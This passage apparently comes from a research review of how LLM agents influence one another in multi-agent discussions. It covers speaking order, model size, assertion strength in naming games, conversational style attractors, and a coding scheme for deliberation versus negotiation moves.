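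These prompts are interventions, so they don't show how agents behave without roles. The low-agreeableness prompt directly instructed the agent not to yield easily, telling it to "resist updating your answer unless strong counter-evidence is provided". In a check with GPT-4o mini and Gemini 3 Flash, Xu and colleagues named only the trait, without such instructions. The stronger agent's influence was then 82.71 per cent with low agreeableness and 78.56 with high, a difference of about 4 points. With the full instructions, the difference for the same pair was 18 points on MMLU-Pro and 21 on GPQA Diamond. Most of the effect therefore seems to come from the explicit instructions.

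Sounding confident did not have the same effect. The stronger agent's influence fell by 3.04 points when the researchers told it to present its reasoning assertively, and by 4.14 when they told it to be reserved and cautious. This is further evidence against the annotation study's suggestion that assertive language explains uneven influence.

### When speaking first doesn't help

On a multiple-choice question, the first speaker has all the information it needs to propose an answer, but it lacks some of that information when each agent knows only part of what the group needs.

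In *The Collaboration Gap*, Davidson, Fourney and colleagues (2025) gave two agents copies of the same maze, with about half the cells hidden in each copy. The agents had to share what they could see and agree on every move. Each pair's score was the proportion of the shortest route it completed, so a pair that stopped two steps short on an eight-step route scored 0.75. A pair of OpenAI's o3 and the weaker GPT-4.1 mini averaged 0.77 when o3 started and 0.62 when GPT-4.1 mini started.

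The first message mattered here because it set the conventions for the discussion. In the examples Davidson and colleagues print, o3 opened by defining a coordinate system, stating where the route began and asking for the missing cells. When GPT-4.1 mini went first, it only explained what the symbols meant, and o3 partly imitated its style and no longer tried to establish a shared map. The weaker model influenced the stronger one, to the pair's disadvantage. The scores can't show which agent changed the other, because they measure only how well the pair did.

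Davidson and colleagues also replaced one of the agents partway through. When o3 wrote the opening message and two weaker agents then finished the maze, their results improved considerably. When two weaker agents started and o3 joined later, it helped less the longer they had already talked. At its first turn, o3 had seen only its own half of the maze, so its opening message could not have contained the whole solution.

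In calendar scheduling, speaking first had a drawback and no measurable benefit. In *CalBench*, Zou, Yao and colleagues (2026) gave five agents private calendars and had three of them at a time find a slot for a meeting. Agents incurred a penalty for moving an existing appointment. First speakers' penalties averaged 1.84 units above those in the best possible schedule and later speakers' averaged 1.86, so there was little sign that first speakers steered the group towards slots convenient for themselves. Among individual models, first speakers' penalties ranged from about one unit lower than later speakers' to 1.3 units higher. None of these differences was statistically significant, but the experiment could have missed a moderate advantage.

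First speakers revealed more about their calendars than later speakers. After each round, Zou and colleagues asked the agents how their beliefs about one another's calendars had changed, and counted the changes that brought those beliefs closer to the truth. By this measure, first speakers leaked the equivalent of 4.71 calendar slots, compared with 3.78 for later speakers.

Speaking later can even be an advantage. Kikuta (2026), in *AI Tour Meeting*, had three agents with different personas plan a day trip by proposing itineraries and voting on them. Each planning meeting ran three times so that every agent took each speaking position once. When the agents wanted similar things, speaking order made no significant difference. When their preferences differed, the group accepted proposals from the second and third speakers more often than proposals from the first. Later speakers had learned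 from earlier proposals and votes what their peers would accept. Most of the first speaker's successful proposals came after it had asked the others what they wanted.

A first speaker's influence may also fade. *Revealing Political Bias in LLMs through Structured Multi-Agent Debate* (2025) describes debates among a Republican, a Democratic and a neutral agent, in all six speaking orders. In the early rounds, all three agents expressed more right-leaning attitudes when the Republican spoke first and more left-leaning ones when the Democrat did. By the closing remarks, attitudes were generally similar whether a partisan or the neutral agent had started. The first speaker's effect lasted in Xu and colleagues' four-round debates, but agents answering a multiple-choice question can all settle on one option early and then have little reason to reconsider it.

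The agents in these studies had personas, political roles or users to represent, except in the maze experiment. The results show that the benefit of speaking first depends on the task, but they don't show how large that benefit would be in a discussion without roles.

### Speaking first and being listed last

Even when all the agents write at once, their messages appear in some order in the next prompt. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) varied only this order in *Key Decision-Makers in Multi-Agent Debates*. Ten agents without personas answered separately, read all the answers and answered again. In one version of the prompt, the correct answers came last.

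For Qwen2.5-3B, this raised accuracy on a set of logic puzzles from 41.2 per cent with the usual fixed order to 64.0 per cent. Stronger models gained less. GPT-4o mini's accuracy rose from 87.2 to 90.4 per cent, and Qwen-Plus's stayed at 94.0 per cent.

In a further test with a few questions, Zhang and colleagues collected 40 correct and 40 incorrect answers to each. They put one group in the prompt first, then gradually added answers from the other. The outcome tended to match whichever answer came later, right or wrong. After 40 answers on one side, about 20 opposing answers were enough to change the outcome half the time.

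Batra and colleagues found that position had a negligible effect, but they used different models and groups of only three. Position may matter more in a long list, although neither experiment tested this directly.

When agents take turns, their messages are usually listed in the order they spoke, so at the start of the next round the first speaker's opening message is the oldest in the record and the last speaker's is the newest. If models give more weight to later text, this order puts the first speaker at a disadvantage, and the first-speaker advantage that Xu and colleagues found would have arisen despite it. An experimenter can separate the two effects by letting agents speak in one order and showing their labelled messages in another.

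### Separating a model from its place in the order

A ranking based on a single speaking order cannot distinguish a model's influence from the influence of its seat, meaning its place in that order. As a simple approximation, the influence of model *m* in seat *s* is

$$I_{ms} = \mu + a_m + b_s,$$

where *μ* is the overall average, *a*ₘ is the contribution of the model and *b*ₛ is the contribution of the seat. If Gemma always speaks first and Mistral always speaks last, the difference between their scores combines both contributions, and no number of extra discussions in that order will separate them.

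Changing the speaking order can reverse which model has more influence. In 11 of Xu and colleagues' 40 combinations, the stronger model won most of the scored disagreements when it spoke first and fewer than half when it spoke last. The largest reversal occurred when Gemini 2.5 Flash worked with two copies of Flash-Lite on SuperGPQA. Flash won 80 per cent of the disagreements in one order and 22 per cent in the other.

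Researchers therefore need to rotate the order so that each model speaks equally often in every position. For three agents, the orders ABC, BCA and CAB do this. But B still speaks directly after A in two of the three and never directly after C, so B's apparent readiness to yield could be a response to A in particular. Using all six orders fixes this problem, which remains if researchers randomise only the starting speaker and keep the sequence the same, as in the annotation study.

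Five agents have 120 possible speaking orders, but ten well-chosen ones can put each agent in every position twice and directly after each other agent twice. With 500 comments to label, each order would be used for 50. Rotating only some positions limits the conclusions a study can draw. Zou and colleagues balanced who spoke first but not who spoke second or third, so they could compare first speakers only with all later speakers as a group.

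Averaging over the turn orders gives each model's overall influence, but researchers should also report the result for each position. The benefit of speaking first shrinks as the gap in skill grows, so the same position can help one model more than another.

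## Differences between models in pulling and yielding

A group may favour one model's answer even when every agent has the same chances to speak. This may be because that model's messages pull its peers strongly, or because it yields little to theirs. Minegishi, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Who Is the Influencer?*, compared models in a game with no fixed turns, no arguments and no correct answer.

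### A contest between meaningless labels

In a naming game, agents repeatedly choose a name for the same thing. Each group had 24 agents, eight from each of three models in one family, such as Claude Opus 5, Sonnet 5 and Haiku 4.5. They could choose only from three meaningless five-letter strings, such as "fmhja". Each agent's memory held the last 20 names it had heard. Before the game, the researchers filled each memory with a single name, a different one for each model, so that the three models disagreed at the start.

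At each step, the program picked two agents at random. The speaker read its memory and wrote a label, and the listener added that label to its own memory and dropped its oldest entry. A game lasted at most 1,440 steps, or 60 per agent. The prompt described the task only as two players repeatedly choosing a label for the same thing. It mentioned no reward or goal of agreement, so an agent had nothing to gain from promoting its label. It also presented every label in the memory as one heard from a partner, which rules out the advantage Batra and colleagues found for text marked as an agent's own.

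When all the agents are copies of one model and start with empty memories, chance decides which label wins. With ordinary words, the agents can also share a bias towards one word. *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (2025) examines how this bias depends on the number of agents. Meaningless strings largely avoid this bias, and the researchers also rotated the strings among the models.

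Models played 108 games within each of seven families: two from OpenAI (GPT-4.1 and GPT-5), two from Google (Gemini and Gemma 4), two from Alibaba (Qwen 2.5 and Qwen 3.5) and Anthropic's Claude 5. In all seven, the strongest model's label won most often, followed by the middle model's and then the weakest model's. The strongest model was the largest where developers publish sizes, and otherwise the best performer. In the Gemma 4 family, the largest model's label won 78 per cent of games, compared with 33 per cent expected by chance.

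The researchers also ran games with two labels, 12 agents from each of two models, and a memory of only six labels.

| Larger and smaller model | Games won by the larger model's label |
|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 122B and 35B | 40 of 48 (83%) |
| Claude Opus 5 and Haiku 4.5 | 39 of 48 (81%) |
| GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini | 32 of 48 (67%) |
| Gemma 4 31B and E4B | 32 of 48 (67%) |

In model families whose sizes are public, the larger model won more often when agents had longer memories. For example, Qwen 2.5 32B (32 billion parameters) beat the 14B version in 56 per cent of games with a memory of six labels and 92 per cent with a memory of 40. GPT-5 showed no such trend. Larger models also had an advantage in groups as small as those in most debate studies. In groups of three agents, one from each Gemma model, the largest model's label won between 50 and 72 per cent of games, depending on memory length.

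In typical three-label games, agents of all three models, including the eventual winners, first drifted towards an even mixture of labels. The group settled on the strongest model's label only afterwards.

Within a family, larger models are usually also more capable, so these games cannot separate the effect of size from that of ability. Another experiment combined three models of similar size, Gemma 4 31B, Qwen 2.5 32B and Qwen 3.5 27B. Their labels won 39, 36 and 25 per cent of games respectively, which is close to an even split. Gemma 4 31B scores 85.2 per cent on MMLU-Pro and Qwen 2.5 32B only 69.0, but this large difference in ability gave Gemma little or no advantage. Size, or something that grows with it, may therefore matter more than ability, though the experiment tested only one combination of models.

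### Assertion strength

Models respond differently to a memory that contains several labels. If label *k* makes up a share *m*ₖ of an agent's memory, Minegishi and colleagues describe the probability that the agent says it as

$$x_k = m_k\Big[1 + w\Big(m_k - \sum_l m_l^2\Big)\Big].$$

A model's assertion strength, *w*, measures how much an agent exaggerates the majority label in its memory. When *w* is zero, the agent says each label as often as it occurs in the memory. If 60 per cent of the memory is one label and 40 per cent another, the smallest Gemma model, with a *w* of 2.52, says the majority label 72 per cent of the time. The largest, with a *w* of 3.44, says it 77 per cent of the time.

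A difference of five points hardly matters in one message, but it can add up over hundreds. To describe the whole group, the researchers use the replicator equation from evolutionary theory, in which a type spreads when its fitness is above average:

$$\frac{d\bar{x}_k}{d\tau} = \bar{x}_k\Big(w_k\,\bar{x}_k - \sum_l w_l\,\bar{x}_l^2\Big).$$

Here *x̄*ₖ is label *k*'s share of what the group says, and *w*ₖ is the assertion strength of the model that started with that label. The label's fitness is *w*ₖ*x̄*ₖ, so a label spreads faster if it is already common and if the model that started with it has high assertion strength. One unit of time *τ* is 20 rounds of 24 steps, about as long as it takes to replace a whole memory.

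The three Gemma models have strengths of 3.44, 3.19 and 2.52. If each label has a third of the group, their fitnesses are 1.147, 1.063 and 0.840, and the average is 1.017. The largest model's label therefore changes at a rate of

$$\tfrac{1}{3}(1.147 - 1.017) \approx +0.043.$$

The same calculation gives about +0.016 for the medium model's label and −0.059 for the smallest model's. At these rates, the shares after one unit of time would be 37.7, 34.9 and 27.4 per cent. The leading label would then grow about twice as fast as at the start, because it would be more common.

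Minegishi and colleagues also express this as an energy that falls as the group moves towards agreement:

$$E = -\tfrac{1}{2}\sum_k w_k\,\bar{x}_k^2.$$

The energy is like the height of a ball in a landscape with three valleys, one for each label. When every agent says label *k*, the energy is −*w*ₖ/2, which is −1.72 for the largest Gemma model's label, −1.59 for the medium model's and −1.26 for the smallest model's, so the largest model's valley is the deepest. The equation always moves the group downhill, but real games also depend on which agents happen to meet, which is why 22 per cent of the Gemma games ended in one of the other valleys.

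The researchers estimated *w* for the three families with public sizes.

| Family | Large | Medium | Small |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 | 3.44 (31B) | 3.19 (26B) | 2.52 (E4B) |
| Qwen 3.5 | 2.91 (122B) | 1.55 (35B) | 0.22 (9B) |
| Qwen 2.5 | 3.01 (32B) | 1.92 (14B) | 0.80 (7B) |

Within each family, larger models have higher assertion strength, but this pattern doesn't hold across families. Gemma's 26B model has a higher value than Qwen's 122B model, and the smallest Gemma model has a higher value than Qwen's 35B model. A game between those last two would be a good test of whether size or assertion strength better predicts the winner, because the smaller model has the higher assertion strength.

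These strengths explain less than they seem to, because the researchers estimated them from the same games whose results they were meant to explain. The match between strength and success is therefore a check of consistency rather than a prediction. The researchers also questioned 18 models one at a time, with prepared memories, to check that a model says a label more often when the label appears more often in its memory. Estimating *w* from those answers and then predicting new games would be a stricter test.

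The theory itself also has a problem. The group equation permanently links each label to the model that started with it, but a model that exaggerates the majority in its memory will do so for any label. Once Haiku's label fills most of an Opus agent's memory, the Opus agent spreads Haiku's label. The theory predicts that the energy should keep falling, but in the games that the smallest model won, it fell in only 42 to 72 per cent of rounds, depending on the family. Minegishi and colleagues tried a version in which each agent's strength supports whatever label it is currently saying. The energy then fell in 78 to 82 per cent of rounds in those games, but all the valleys had the same depth, so the theory no longer predicted a winner.

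Explanations of why some models are more assertive than others are still conjecture. Minegishi and colleagues suggest in-context learning, a model's ability to pick up a pattern from the text in its prompt, which tends to improve with size. A model that consistently follows the pattern in its memory keeps repeating the majority label when a few different labels appear there, while a less consistent model is more likely to switch to one of the new labels. On this account, a strong model gains influence through consistency, even though its label is no better. The researchers did not vary in-context learning separately from size. Their method also failed to distinguish the assertion strengths of large and medium commercial models, whose sizes are not public, even though the large ones won more games.

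### Pull on the style of a conversation

Models limited to labels from a fixed list can't use persuasion or style. In *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, Ko and Geiping (2026) had pairs of agents discuss 20 controversial topics, such as school uniforms and the death penalty, for 20 turns each. They turned every message into an embedding and subtracted the average for its topic, so the result reflected the models more than the topic.

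In self-play, all the models' messages began in roughly the same region of the embedding space, but each model tended to end in its own region. Ko and Geiping compare this region to an attractor, a state that a physical system settles into. They then paired different models and measured how far each model's last message was from where that model ended in self-play.

For one topic, let **s**_A be the embedding of model A's last message in self-play and **m**_A that of its last message in conversation with B. The partnerward pull on A is

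$$\alpha_A = \frac{(\mathbf{m}_A-\mathbf{s}_A)\cdot(\mathbf{s}_B-\mathbf{s}_A)}{\lVert \mathbf{s}_B-\mathbf{s}_A\rVert^2}.$$

A value of 0 means that A moved no closer to B's usual endpoint along the line between them, and 1 means that it moved the whole distance. The dominance of A over B is the pull on B minus the pull on A, and pair contraction measures how much closer together the two models ended than they do in self-play:

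$$\Delta_{A\succ B} = \alpha_B - \alpha_A, \qquad C = 1 - \frac{\lVert \mathbf{m}_A-\mathbf{m}_B\rVert}{\lVert \mathbf{s}_A-\mathbf{s}_B\rVert}.$$

Suppose, on a flat map, that A usually ends at (0, 0) and B at (10, 0), but in conversation with each other A ends at (2, 5) and B at (4, −4). A moved 0.2 of the way towards B and B moved 0.6 of the way towards A, so A's dominance is the difference, 0.4. The two are still about 9.2 apart, a contraction of only 8 per cent, because they also moved sideways in opposite directions. Similarly, when Claude Haiku talked with Nemotron, a model from Nvidia, Haiku's dominance was 0.538 but the contraction was only 4 per cent.

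The average contraction over 17 pairings was 23.6 per cent, so the models usually became more alike but still wrote quite differently. The table gives the average pull on each model and how widely its self-play endpoints spread across topics.

| Model | Average pull towards the partner | Spread of self-play endpoints |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku | 0.266 | 0.300 |
| Qwen 3.5 | 0.357 | 0.138 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.442 | 0.143 |
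| Grok 4.1 | 0.517 | 0.312 |
| Gemini Flash | 0.540 | 0.072 |
| Nemotron | 0.588 | 0.375 |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 0.665 | 0.384 |

Claude Haiku yielded least and GPT-4.1 nano most, though nano's position in the table is based on a single pairing, with GPT-4o mini. Haiku had five partners. It dominated four of them by 0.26 to 0.54, but its lead of 0.04 over Qwen was within the margin of error.

The dominance scores also fit a single order, with Haiku first, followed by Qwen, GPT-4o mini, Gemini, Grok and Nemotron. No model dominates one ranked above it, though several of the differences are too small to be certain. The order depends on how dominance is calculated. When Ko and Geiping averaged the endpoints over all topics first, the direction of dominance reversed in 7 of the 17 pairings. They prefer the topic-by-topic figures because averaging first hides much of the sideways movement and exaggerates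 the contraction, which rises to 44 per cent.

Part of the measured pull may not come from the partner's influence. Suppose A's conversations with its own copy end at (0, 0) on average, but the one used as the baseline ended at (0, 3). If A then ends at (0, 0) with B, whose usual endpoint is (10, 0), the formula gives a pull of 9/109, or about 0.08, even though A has only returned to its own average. The error could be larger in a space with hundreds of dimensions, where a conversation can deviate in many directions at once.

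This error would make models with variable endpoints seem to yield more. Among Qwen, GPT-4o mini, Grok, Nemotron and GPT-4.1 nano, the pull increases in the same order as the spread across topics, so some of that ranking may reflect variability, although the spread is only a rough guide to how much repeated conversations on one topic would differ. Claude Haiku's position is more secure, because it yielded least even though its endpoints were quite variable. Ko and Geiping estimated that ordinary variation accounted for most of the sideways movement, but they give no such baseline for the pull.

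The mixed conversations also assigned roles. The prompt told one agent to support a position and the other to oppose it, gave each reasons, and added that "intrinsically, you believe in this viewpoint". Only self-play also had a version with neutral roles, and the models again ended in separate regions. Their typical styles therefore don't depend on having opposite sides, but the experiment didn't test how strongly different models would pull each other if neither had a side to defend.

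To find out which traits had shifted, Ko and Geiping had another model score the messages for flattery, agreement and other traits. Claude Haiku often commented on the conversation itself, and its partners did so more with Haiku than with copies of themselves. In a debate about banning phones in schools, Haiku asked whether the two agents had "actually stress-tested this consensus". Gemini called this "a critical metacognitive insight" and took up the theme. But Gemini Flash Lite, GPT-4o mini and Qwen raised their partners' flattery more than Haiku did.

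The agents also rated their own stance from 1 to 5 after each turn, and these ratings followed no common pattern. Gemini, GPT and Qwen agents tended to move towards the middle from either side, and some GPT agents that were supposed to oppose a proposal ended up supporting it. Grok stayed strongly supportive even where its messages became more similar to its partner's, which suggests that a model can influence another's style without changing its stance.

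### Whether larger models lead in other tasks

Claude Haiku 4.5 took part in both experiments. It was the weakest of the three Claude models in the naming game, where its label won only 9 of 48 games against Opus 5's, but it had the strongest pull in the conversations. The results are compatible because Haiku faced different opponents and a different task in the conversations. They mean that a model's rank within its family poorly predicts its influence on models from other families.

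In the closest test of the size effect by another group, Laustsen and colleagues found weaker support for it, even within model families. They paired large and small versions of Gemma, Llama and Qwen to detect sarcasm, judge sentiment and answer common-sense questions. The larger models were more persuasive on average, but most of that advantage came from large models persuading copies of themselves. When a large and a small model disagreed, the large one had no systematic advantage. The small Gemma and Llama models were about as influential as the large ones or more so, while the small Qwen model rarely persuaded the large one.

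Differences between the two designs might explain this. In the naming game, small differences build up over many exchanges without explanations. Laustsen and colleagues allowed only one exchange, with explanations, so a small model may make up for less consistent reading with a good argument. The results may instead differ because Laustsen and colleagues used older versions of the models in a compressed format.

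Of the four main models that Laustsen and colleagues compared across families, the smallest, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, influenced its peers strongly and was influenced little by them. In the sarcasm task, its influence scores on its peers ranged from 0.53 to 0.89, while the average influence on it was 0.28, the lowest of the four. The other three models had 27, 70 and 72 billion parameters.

How much a model changed its answer depended more on that model than on the peer whose answer it read. The standard deviation of the models' average scores was 0.19 for being influenced and 0.10 for influencing others. Pulling and yielding are also separate traits. Gemma 3 27B persuaded its peers well in all three tasks but was also the model they influenced most, with averages of 0.78 to 0.89.

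Gemma almost always gave the same label when it judged a text alone several times. Across all models and tasks, models with more consistent standalone answers tended to be easier to influence. This counts somewhat against the idea that steadiness explains influence, although consistency in judging a text is not the same as consistency in reading a memory full of labels. A model that follows its context closely may keep its label when the context supports it, but yield readily when the context contains a good argument from a peer.

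A peer can also strengthen the answer it argues against. Laustsen and colleagues call this backfiring. It occurred in about 15 per cent of cases in the sarcasm task, 12 per cent in the common-sense task and 7 per cent in the sentiment task. Smaller peers caused stronger backfiring, perhaps because their explanations were worse. Larger models may therefore have an advantage that the main influence score does not measure, since it counts only movement towards the peer's answer.

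Longer discussions in free text also show no consistent effect of model size. He and colleagues had five models post messages about Noah. The models ranged from GPT-4o mini, which the paper lists at 8 billion parameters, to DeepSeek V3, with 671 billion. Under the simple averaging model, DeepSeek's share of the eventual consensus was less than half that of Mistral Large, which has 123 billion. DeepSeek had started with an extreme stance, and He and colleagues found that models with moderate stances often acted as go-betweens.

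*KoAGE* (2026) reports a clearer imbalance in a task where the agents coined their own names, which is closer to thematic labelling. Communities combining four models, each with a persona, agreed on 31 names in Korean. GPT-5.6 sol had proposed 13 of them, Gemini 3 Flash 12, and the other two models 6 between them. The proposer of the adopted name had spoken first in only 8 sessions, so turn order cannot explain most of the imbalance. These counts don't separate persuasive models from productive ones, because a model that suggests more names will have more of them adopted even if its peers treat every suggestion alike.

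An agent that refuses to yield can block agreement without leading the group. *Network Topology Does Not Matter* (2026) reports on groups in which 10 per cent of the agents never changed their opinion. The average final opinion moved by at most 0.15, but the groups often failed to agree. Among Llama agents, the proportion of runs ending in consensus fell from 100 per cent to zero. In DeGroot's model, resistance gives an agent more influence over the consensus, but in these groups it mostly prevented consensus.

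The same paper found that a group's final position depended on the model's own tendencies. Groups of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model came to accept false claims, but groups of the 3-billion-parameter version did not, nor did groups of Llama, Mistral and Gemma models with 7 to 9 billion parameters.

### When one answer is correct

A stronger model may have another advantage when a question has a correct answer, because it is right more often. *Physics of Agents* (El, Paeng and colleagues, 2026) tested whether correct answers have more influence. Groups of 32 agents discussed two-option mathematics problems for eight rounds. Most groups were copies of one model, and each agent had seen the worked solution to a different problem. The prompt also described an agent's neighbours (the peers whose messages it received) as friendly or unfriendly.

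They modelled the probability that agent *i* chooses the first option as

$$P(s_i=+1) = \sigma\Big(\sum_j b_j\,s_j + g_i\Big).$$

Here *s*ⱼ is +1 if neighbour *j* currently prefers the first option and −1 if it prefers the second, *b*ⱼ is that neighbour's weight, *g*ᵢ is the agent's own leaning, and *σ* turns the total into a probability. The weights depended on whether the neighbour was friendly and whether its current answer was correct. These are the estimates for friendly neighbours:

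| Model | Weight when correct | Weight when wrong |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 3.22 | 2.91 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2.12 | 1.81 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 2.04 | 1.78 |
| Gemma 3n E4B | 1.30 | 1.16 |

Correct neighbours had 11 to 17 per cent more weight than wrong ones. Since all the agents in these groups were copies of the same model, the difference cannot come from one model being more persuasive. Correct answers may come with better reasons. But El and colleagues estimated the weights from ordinary discussions, so part of the difference may come from agents that would have corrected themselves anyway.

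Other groups had 32 agents based on GPT-5.6 sol and 32 based on DeepSeek-V4-Flash. The equation predicted changes of opinion about equally well for both models, but this comparison did not establish which model influenced the other more.

If models are more easily swayed toward correct answers than toward wrong ones, a stronger model will often prevail on factual questions because it is right more often, even if it is no more persuasive in general. This could partly explain why the stronger agents succeeded in the multiple-choice teams that Xu, Hooi and Qiao studied. The advantage would disappear in the naming game, where no name is correct, and would be smaller for thematic labels, where several answers are defensible.

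The five models in the annotation experiment came from four developers, so a ranking by size would have little support. Llama 3.3 was the most plausible leader in that experiment, but it did not lead consistently elsewhere. It had the second-smallest share of the consensus in He and colleagues' discussion. When Laustsen and colleagues paired it with Qwen2.5-72B, Qwen influenced Llama more than Llama influenced Qwen in all three tasks.

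## Leadership and bargaining moves in the conversation

The comparisons of models measured influence mostly by its results, such as a changed answer or a winning label. Researchers can also study what agents write during a discussion, including who assigns tasks, who agrees with whom and who offers a compromise. These moves can make a discussion without assigned roles look like a chaired meeting or a negotiation. Researchers need to check their effect separately, because an agent can give instructions that no other agent follows.

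### Who gives the instructions

El Kandoussi counted these moves in 13,786 messages from 208 discussions. In the main series, seven different models planned a food delivery app with a €50,000 budget and a three-month deadline. A code counted for a message only if both judge models assigned it. A message was coded as leading if it gave a named peer a task, and as agreeing if it named a peer and expressed agreement. Other codes covered very short messages without content, comments on the conversation itself, and messages that named at least two specific technologies.

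To check whether the judges applied the codes in the same way, El Kandoussi used Cohen's kappa,

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e},$$

where *p*ₒ is how often two coders agree and *p*ₑ is how often they would agree by chance. The correction matters for rare moves. If each judge assigned a code to a random 5 per cent of messages, the two would still agree on 90.5 per cent of them. Actual agreement of 95 per cent would then give a kappa of only 0.47. El Kandoussi's judges reached 0.71 for leading and 0.70 for agreeing, which is substantial agreement.

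An agent's profile is the mix of codes its messages received. Profiles were much less alike in mixed groups than in groups of eight copies of Llama 3.3, where their average similarity was 0.85. Different models therefore seem to converse differently, although the comparison uses copies of only one model. With an empty prompt, mixed groups became about as uniform as the copies, but part of this change may come from the codebook, because a message counts as leading or agreeing only if it includes a name, and agents given no names have less reason to address one another by name.

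The codebook also affects the comparison with agents working alone. Only 4.2 per cent of messages from lone agents received any of the five codes, compared with 64.3 per cent in groups, and none were coded as leading or agreeing. This was nearly inevitable, because an agent without peers has nobody to name. The change in technical detail is more informative, because an agent doesn't need a peer to mention a technology. Messages that named at least two technologies fell from 39 per cent in groups to 4 per cent in isolation.

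In one message that the judges coded as leading, an agent told a peer to finish connecting the app to a payment service by Thursday. The project was fictional, so the peer had nothing to connect. El Kandoussi did not record whether agents accepted such tasks or whether the assignments changed the plan. Finding out would require running the peer without the request in its prompt, the same kind of control needed for changed answers.

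The study came closer to testing leadership because one agent, DeepSeek-R1, didn't work. Every call to it returned an error notice that the other agents could read. They responded to its absence 13 times in the main series, across 6 of 21 discussions. Eight of these messages only noted the absence. In two others an agent took over the missing work, and in the remaining three an agent redistributed it. Reorganising the group was therefore much rarer than assigning tasks in a plan.

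Even long projects don't necessarily need an agent that directs the others. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams*, gave teams 12 hours for tasks such as speeding up graphics-chip code or formalising a mathematical proof. The agents had no roles, manager or assigned work, and could post notes in a shared forum at any time.

These teams benefited from contact between their members. On a task of classifying points in a network, a team of ten averaged 79.0 points, while the best of ten agents working separately averaged 69.1. Teams in which one agent assigned the work did worse than teams without a manager. However, each team was scored on the best solution any member submitted, so the agents never had to agree. A group that has to produce a single label may benefit more from having one member make the final decision.

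### Roles that agents choose for themselves

Agents that pick their own roles may not keep them. In *Drop the Hierarchy and Roles*, Dochkina (2026) had groups of agents work through synthetic business tasks. In the most successful set-up, the agents worked in a fixed order, and each read its predecessors' finished work before choosing a role or sitting the task out. Sixteen agents running Claude Sonnet 4.6 used 115 different role names in ten tasks, and groups of eight produced 5,006 across the experiment. Dochkina's index of role stability was close to zero.

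Counting names probably exaggerates the change. "Security architect" and "lead security architect" would count as different roles, and different tasks call for different titles. The index is also hard to interpret. Dochkina reports that, in a more structured set-up, stability rose from 0.750 with 4 agents to 0.906 with 64. Elsewhere the paper gives the share of unique role names at those group sizes as 75 and 91 per cent, which would suggest changing roles rather than stable ones.

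The finding is still plausible, because copies of one model have no lasting differences that would lead the same agent to take the same role each time. El Kandoussi's mixed groups did have such differences. A model can therefore have recognisable habits in conversation even if no agent holds a position in the group. An agent can also have stable influence without a stable title. In Dochkina's fixed order, the first agent always wrote before its peers, whatever it called itself.

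### Human pairs without assigned roles

People also differ in whether they let one person lead. Jeknić, Schlangen and Koller (2024), in *A Dialogue Game for Eliciting Balanced Collaboration*, asked pairs of players to put five objects in the same places in a picture of a room. The players could not see each other's screens and had to agree on positions by chat. In 32.9 per cent of the 73 games, one player mostly led in each round, though in about a quarter of these the leader changed between rounds. In 37.0 per cent of all games, both players suggested positions, and the remaining pairs switched styles between the first and second rounds. The pairs with a leader in both rounds had the lowest scores.

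To measure dominance, Jeknić and colleagues combined how much each player wrote with how often. If player A sent more messages than player B, their scores are

$$D_A = v_A\,L(r), \qquad D_B = v_B\,\big(1-L(r)\big), \qquad r = \frac{n_A-n_B}{n_A+n_B}.$$

*v* is a player's average message length, *n* is the share of messages that the player sent, and *L*(*r*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*r*)) reduces the effect of very large differences. If A sends 60 per cent of the messages and both players average ten words, A scores 5.5 and B scores 4.5. In pairs with a leader, the average difference rose from 1.47 in the first round to 2.37 in the second, while in pairs where both players suggested positions, it fell from 1.17 to 0.98.

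This score measures talk rather than influence, because a player whose partner ignores their long messages would still count as dominant. The pairs with a leader did poorly, but leading may not have been the cause. In some of these pairs, one player had to coax suggestions out of the other, and an unresponsive partner could explain both the one-sided conversation and the poor result.

### Negotiation, persuasion and deliberation

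The players in this game had to agree on positions, but they shared a single score, so neither could gain at the other's expense. They were negotiating in the everyday sense, but Douglas Walton and Erik Krabbe, two theorists of argument, define negotiation more strictly. *Dialogue Types And Argumentative Behaviors* (2014) explains that Walton and Krabbe distinguished six types of dialogue, each defined by its starting situation and its goal. Negotiation begins with conflicting interests and aims at a settlement. Persuasion begins with conflicting opinions, and deliberation with a need to decide together what to do.

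Suppose two researchers have to label a comment complaining that the last bus leaves before the night shift ends. If one thinks the comment is about transport, the other thinks it is about working conditions, and each tries to convince the other, their conversation is persuasion. If neither has a firm view but they need a label by the end of the meeting, they are deliberating. If each wants the label that suits their own study, and would still want it even if they fully agreed on what the comment means, they are negotiating.

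Interests conflict when there are two possible outcomes, *x* and *y*, for which

$$u_A(x) > u_A(y) \quad\text{and}\quad u_B(y) > u_B(x),$$

where *u* is how much an outcome is worth to a party. In the annotation experiment, nobody gave the agents anything to gain from one label rather than another. An agent might defend its label as the more accurate one, but that is an opinion, and a good argument could remove the disagreement. By this definition the task called for deliberation, with some persuasion along the way.

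### Coding the moves

Deliberation and negotiation share many moves, so an analyst needs codes that separate the shared moves from those that suggest bargaining. The following scheme has eight codes.

| Code | What the agent does | Where it fits |
|---|---|---|
| Proposal | Suggests a label | Any joint decision |
| Counter-proposal | Answers a proposal with a different one | Any joint decision |
| Reasoned concession | Gives way and cites evidence or an argument | Mainly persuasion and deliberation |
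| Unexplained concession | Gives way without a reason | Any joint decision |
| Blend | Combines parts of different labels | Any joint decision |
| Conditional offer | Will give way if the peer also gives something up | Mainly bargaining |
| Trade across issues | Gives way on one question in return for another | Mainly bargaining |
| Threat to withhold agreement | Will block a decision unless the peer gives way | Mainly bargaining |

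In an invented exchange, agents A and B have to label the comment about the bus and decide whether to record that its author is angry. A proposes "Poor public transport", and B makes a counter-proposal, "Neglect of night workers". A then makes a reasoned concession, agreeing that the label should include the workers because the comment mentions no other passengers. B offers a blend of the two labels, "Public transport neglects night workers".

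Up to this point, A and B could both be looking for the most accurate label. Then A offers to give up the words "public transport" if B gives up "neglects". B proposes a trade across issues, offering to drop "neglects" if A agrees to record the anger. A threatens to reject every label as long as B insists on recording the anger. Finally, B concedes without explanation, writing "Night workers without a bus" and not mentioning the anger again.

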